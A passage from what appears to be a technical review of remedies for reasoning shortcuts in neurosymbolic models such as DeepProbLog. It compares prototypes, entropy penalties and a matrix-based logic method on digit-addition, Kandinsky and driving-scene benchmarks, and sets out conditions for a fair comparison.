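| **Kand-Logic** | | | |
| DeepProbLog | 33 / 25 | 80 / 91 | 99 / 94 |
| Semantic loss | 33 / 20 | 76 / 90 | 88 / 92 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 34 / 22 | 74 / 90 | 78 / 90 |

The prototypes greatly improved all three methods on MNAdd-EvenOdd. The drop in label F1 for the semantic loss looks like another effect of averaging, since label accuracy was still 97%. Three sums scoring about 0.98 and one extra class scoring zero would average 0.74.

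Pretraining can come closer to prototypes than the table suggests. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia repeated it before every training epoch, the semantic loss reached a concept F1 of 94% and DeepProbLog 81%, but Logic Tensor Networks reached only 19%. The main advantage of prototypes on this task is that they worked reliably with every method.

The increase from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the DeepProbLog baseline had not learned the task. Its label F1 was only 33%, the score for always giving the same answer, compared with 87% in the rsbench paper, so its poor concepts are not evidence of a shortcut. Ordinary pretraining also achieved almost all of the gain in concept quality when shape and colour had separate networks. With a shared network, DeepProbLog reached only 58%.

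Prototypes raised DeepProbLog's label score on Kand-Logic from 80% to 99%, which is surprising because the model still gets 6% of its concepts wrong. If those errors were random, only a third of the inputs would have all 18 concepts right, and many labels would be wrong. Most of the errors must therefore leave the patterns intact. For example, the object detector may list the figures in a different order from the annotations, which would lower the concept score without affecting the label.

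### Driving scenes

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues also tested their remedies on BDD-OIA, the dataset of dashcam images, using DeepProbLog.

| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| with entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| with concept supervision | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| with both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The entropy penalty helped more here than it did for DeepProbLog on digits, without lowering label performance. Concept supervision made the concepts as good as those of an extractor trained on the annotations alone, but label F1 fell by three points.

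For the prototypes, Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated all 21 concepts in 126 images. They claim in their abstract that results on this task improved significantly. Concept F1 doubled from 8% to 16%, but simple guessing does about as well. The last two rows of the next table are calculated from the concept frequencies they report for the training images.

| Model | Concept accuracy | Concept F1 | Collapse | Label F1 |
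|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 62% | 8% | 0.82 | 61% |
| trained on the same annotations | 81% | 11% | 0.51 | 53% |
| with prototypes | 60% | 16% | 0.35 | 41% |
| Answering "yes" at random 37% of the time | 60% | 15% | | |
| Always answering "yes" | 12% | 20% | | |

If the test images have similar frequencies, the prototypes' concept scores almost match those of random guessing. These scores do not prove that the model was guessing, because they are averages and it may have recognised some concepts well and others badly. Its lower collapse is not evidence against guessing, since random answers also produce many different combinations. The fall in label F1 from 61% to 41% also gives reason to doubt that the concepts improved. The corrected concept scores for BEARS and the diffusion models, 19% and 18.5%, are no better than those from always answering "yes" either.

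The annotations may be part of the problem. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show an image in which pedestrians cross the road but are not annotated, apparently because the car has stopped for a red light. In another, the annotated rider is already far away. A prototype built from a few positive examples is sensitive to such cases, whereas a digit prototype needs only one clear image.

As the researchers added more training images with only action labels, the concepts of ordinary DeepProbLog got worse, even though it also received the 126 annotated images. Label-only data can thus undo what a model has learned from a few annotations. The prototype model stayed stable as these images were added.

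### Matrix-based logic programming

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, attribute shortcuts partly to the way a system connects its network to its rules. They write the rules as a matrix with one row per rule and one column per elementary statement, such as "the images show a 2 and a 3". Every statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A rule with n conditions applies to the degree

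max(0, sum of the n degrees − (n − 1)).

The constraint for the sum 5 applies when the label is 5 but no pair of digits that add up to 5 is present. Training pushes the degree to which it applies towards zero. The researchers argue that this forces the network to commit to definite digits, while other systems can satisfy the rules and leave the digits uncertain.

The formula gives little reason to expect this. Suppose the degree of truth of a pair is the product of the probabilities of its two digits, and p is the sum of these products over all pairs that add up to 5. The loss on the constraint is then −log p, which DeepProbLog and the semantic loss already use, so the best solutions are the same, including the shortcuts.

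The experiments started with MNAdd-Half, which has the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, and then added more sums. The table gives digit accuracy in percent. NeurASP, another system that combines neural networks with logic rules, received a list of all permitted pairs.

| Training sums | Matrix method | NeurASP | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 41.1 | 41.1 | 0.2 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
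| plus 0 + 2 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 80.1 | 91.7 | 0.2 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 81.8 | 99.4 | 0.2 | 23.2 | 19.1 |
| plus all three | 99.5 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 |

On the original task, the matrix method still learned a shortcut. Every shortcut in this task reads only the digits 0 and 1 correctly. These digits make up 41.2% of the MNIST test images from 0 to 4, so a score of 41.1% is what a shortcut would produce.

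Adding the sum 0 + 2 removes all shortcuts because it determines how 2 is read, and the existing sums then determine how 3 and 4 are read. This remedy acts on the data and would work the same way for any of the systems. The differences in the lower rows therefore reflect how well each system trained. NeurASP needed fewer sums than the matrix method.

The other systems' scores also suggest failed training. Zeros make up 19.1% of the test images, so the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks probably read everything as 0. DeepProbLog's 0.2% cannot come from a shortcut, because every solution reads 0 and 1 correctly. In the 2024 experiments with BEARS, unmodified DeepProbLog read 43% of the digits on this task correctly and got 98% of the sums right. Something must have gone wrong in training or evaluating these baselines.

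Takemura and Inoue also tested a different kind of failure, using a digit classifier that had labels for every digit except 6 and a rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A model can satisfy this rule by never recognising a 9 in a rotated image. DeepProbLog, NeurASP and the semantic loss recognised none of the 6s, while the matrix method recognised 92% and DeepStochLog, a relative of DeepProbLog, recognised 98%. When 9 was the missing digit, the matrix method recognised only 66% and DeepStochLog 96%. The setup makes the task easier, though, because all the unlabelled training images show the missing digit, so a model could learn it by giving them all the one remaining label.

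In a third experiment, the label was the sum of two digits modulo k, the remainder after division by k. With k = 9, the digits 0 and 9 are interchangeable, so a model can be expected to get about nine of the ten digits right. More generally, the expected limit on accuracy is about k × 10%. DeepProbLog came close to this limit for several values of k, with 29% for 3, 39% for 4, 71% for 7, 79% for 8 and 89.5% for 9. The matrix method reached only 63.5% for k = 9, but it trained in about 140 seconds, while DeepProbLog took nearly an hour.

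### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison of remedies should give every model the same concept annotations. Annotating all 4s and 9s in MNAdd-EvenOdd takes more than 300 times as many labels as annotating one example per digit, so the 2023 scores for concept supervision and the 2025 scores for prototypes are not directly comparable. Andolfi and Giunchiglia handle this well on the digit task, where they give the pretrained models the same ten labels. Their account of BDD-OIA is less clear. They mention 126 annotated images in one place and about 200 examples per concept in another, and both figures can be right only if some images count more than once.

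The models being compared should also use the same image network, but on the digit task the prototype models use a different one from the baselines. Some of the improvement could come from that difference. Training the prototype models' network with an ordinary output layer on the same ten labels would show whether it does.

Developers who have only labels must be able to choose a remedy's settings. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues chose theirs by label performance on validation data. This is realistic but puts some remedies at a disadvantage, because a model with a shortcut can predict every label correctly, and selecting by label performance does not favor settings that produce better concepts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia compare different spreads for the randomly placed prototypes by their concept scores, which a developer could do only with more annotations than the method is supposed to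 need.

The results also depend on help with perception. In the 2025 Kand-Logic experiments, an object detector cut out the figures for all models, so the results do not show whether prototypes work on whole images. For BDD-OIA, the models received features from a detector trained on driving images, passed through a layer from an earlier concept bottleneck model for the same dataset. Such models normally learn from concept annotations, and if this one did, the features already contain information from far more than 126 annotated images.

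Several published scores cannot be compared with each other. Unmodified DeepProbLog has a concept F1 on BDD-OIA of 39% in the 2023 paper, 8% in the 2025 paper, and 10% in the corrected results of van Krieken and colleagues. Because these baselines differ so much, scores of 48% for the entropy penalty and 16% for prototypes do not show that the entropy penalty works better. Takemura and Inoue report accuracy on individual digits from 0 to 4, while the BEARS experiments measured it on the training pairs, in which 0 and 1 are slightly more common. The same shortcut therefore scores 41% in one paper and 43% in the other.

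SDD-OIA, the rendered driving task in rsbench, would be a better test of whether gains on digits carry over to driving. Its concept labels come from the program that generated each scene, so annotator error could not explain a low score. Researchers could give each remedy the same small number of annotated scenes and then change the traffic rules to see which models still make the right decisions.
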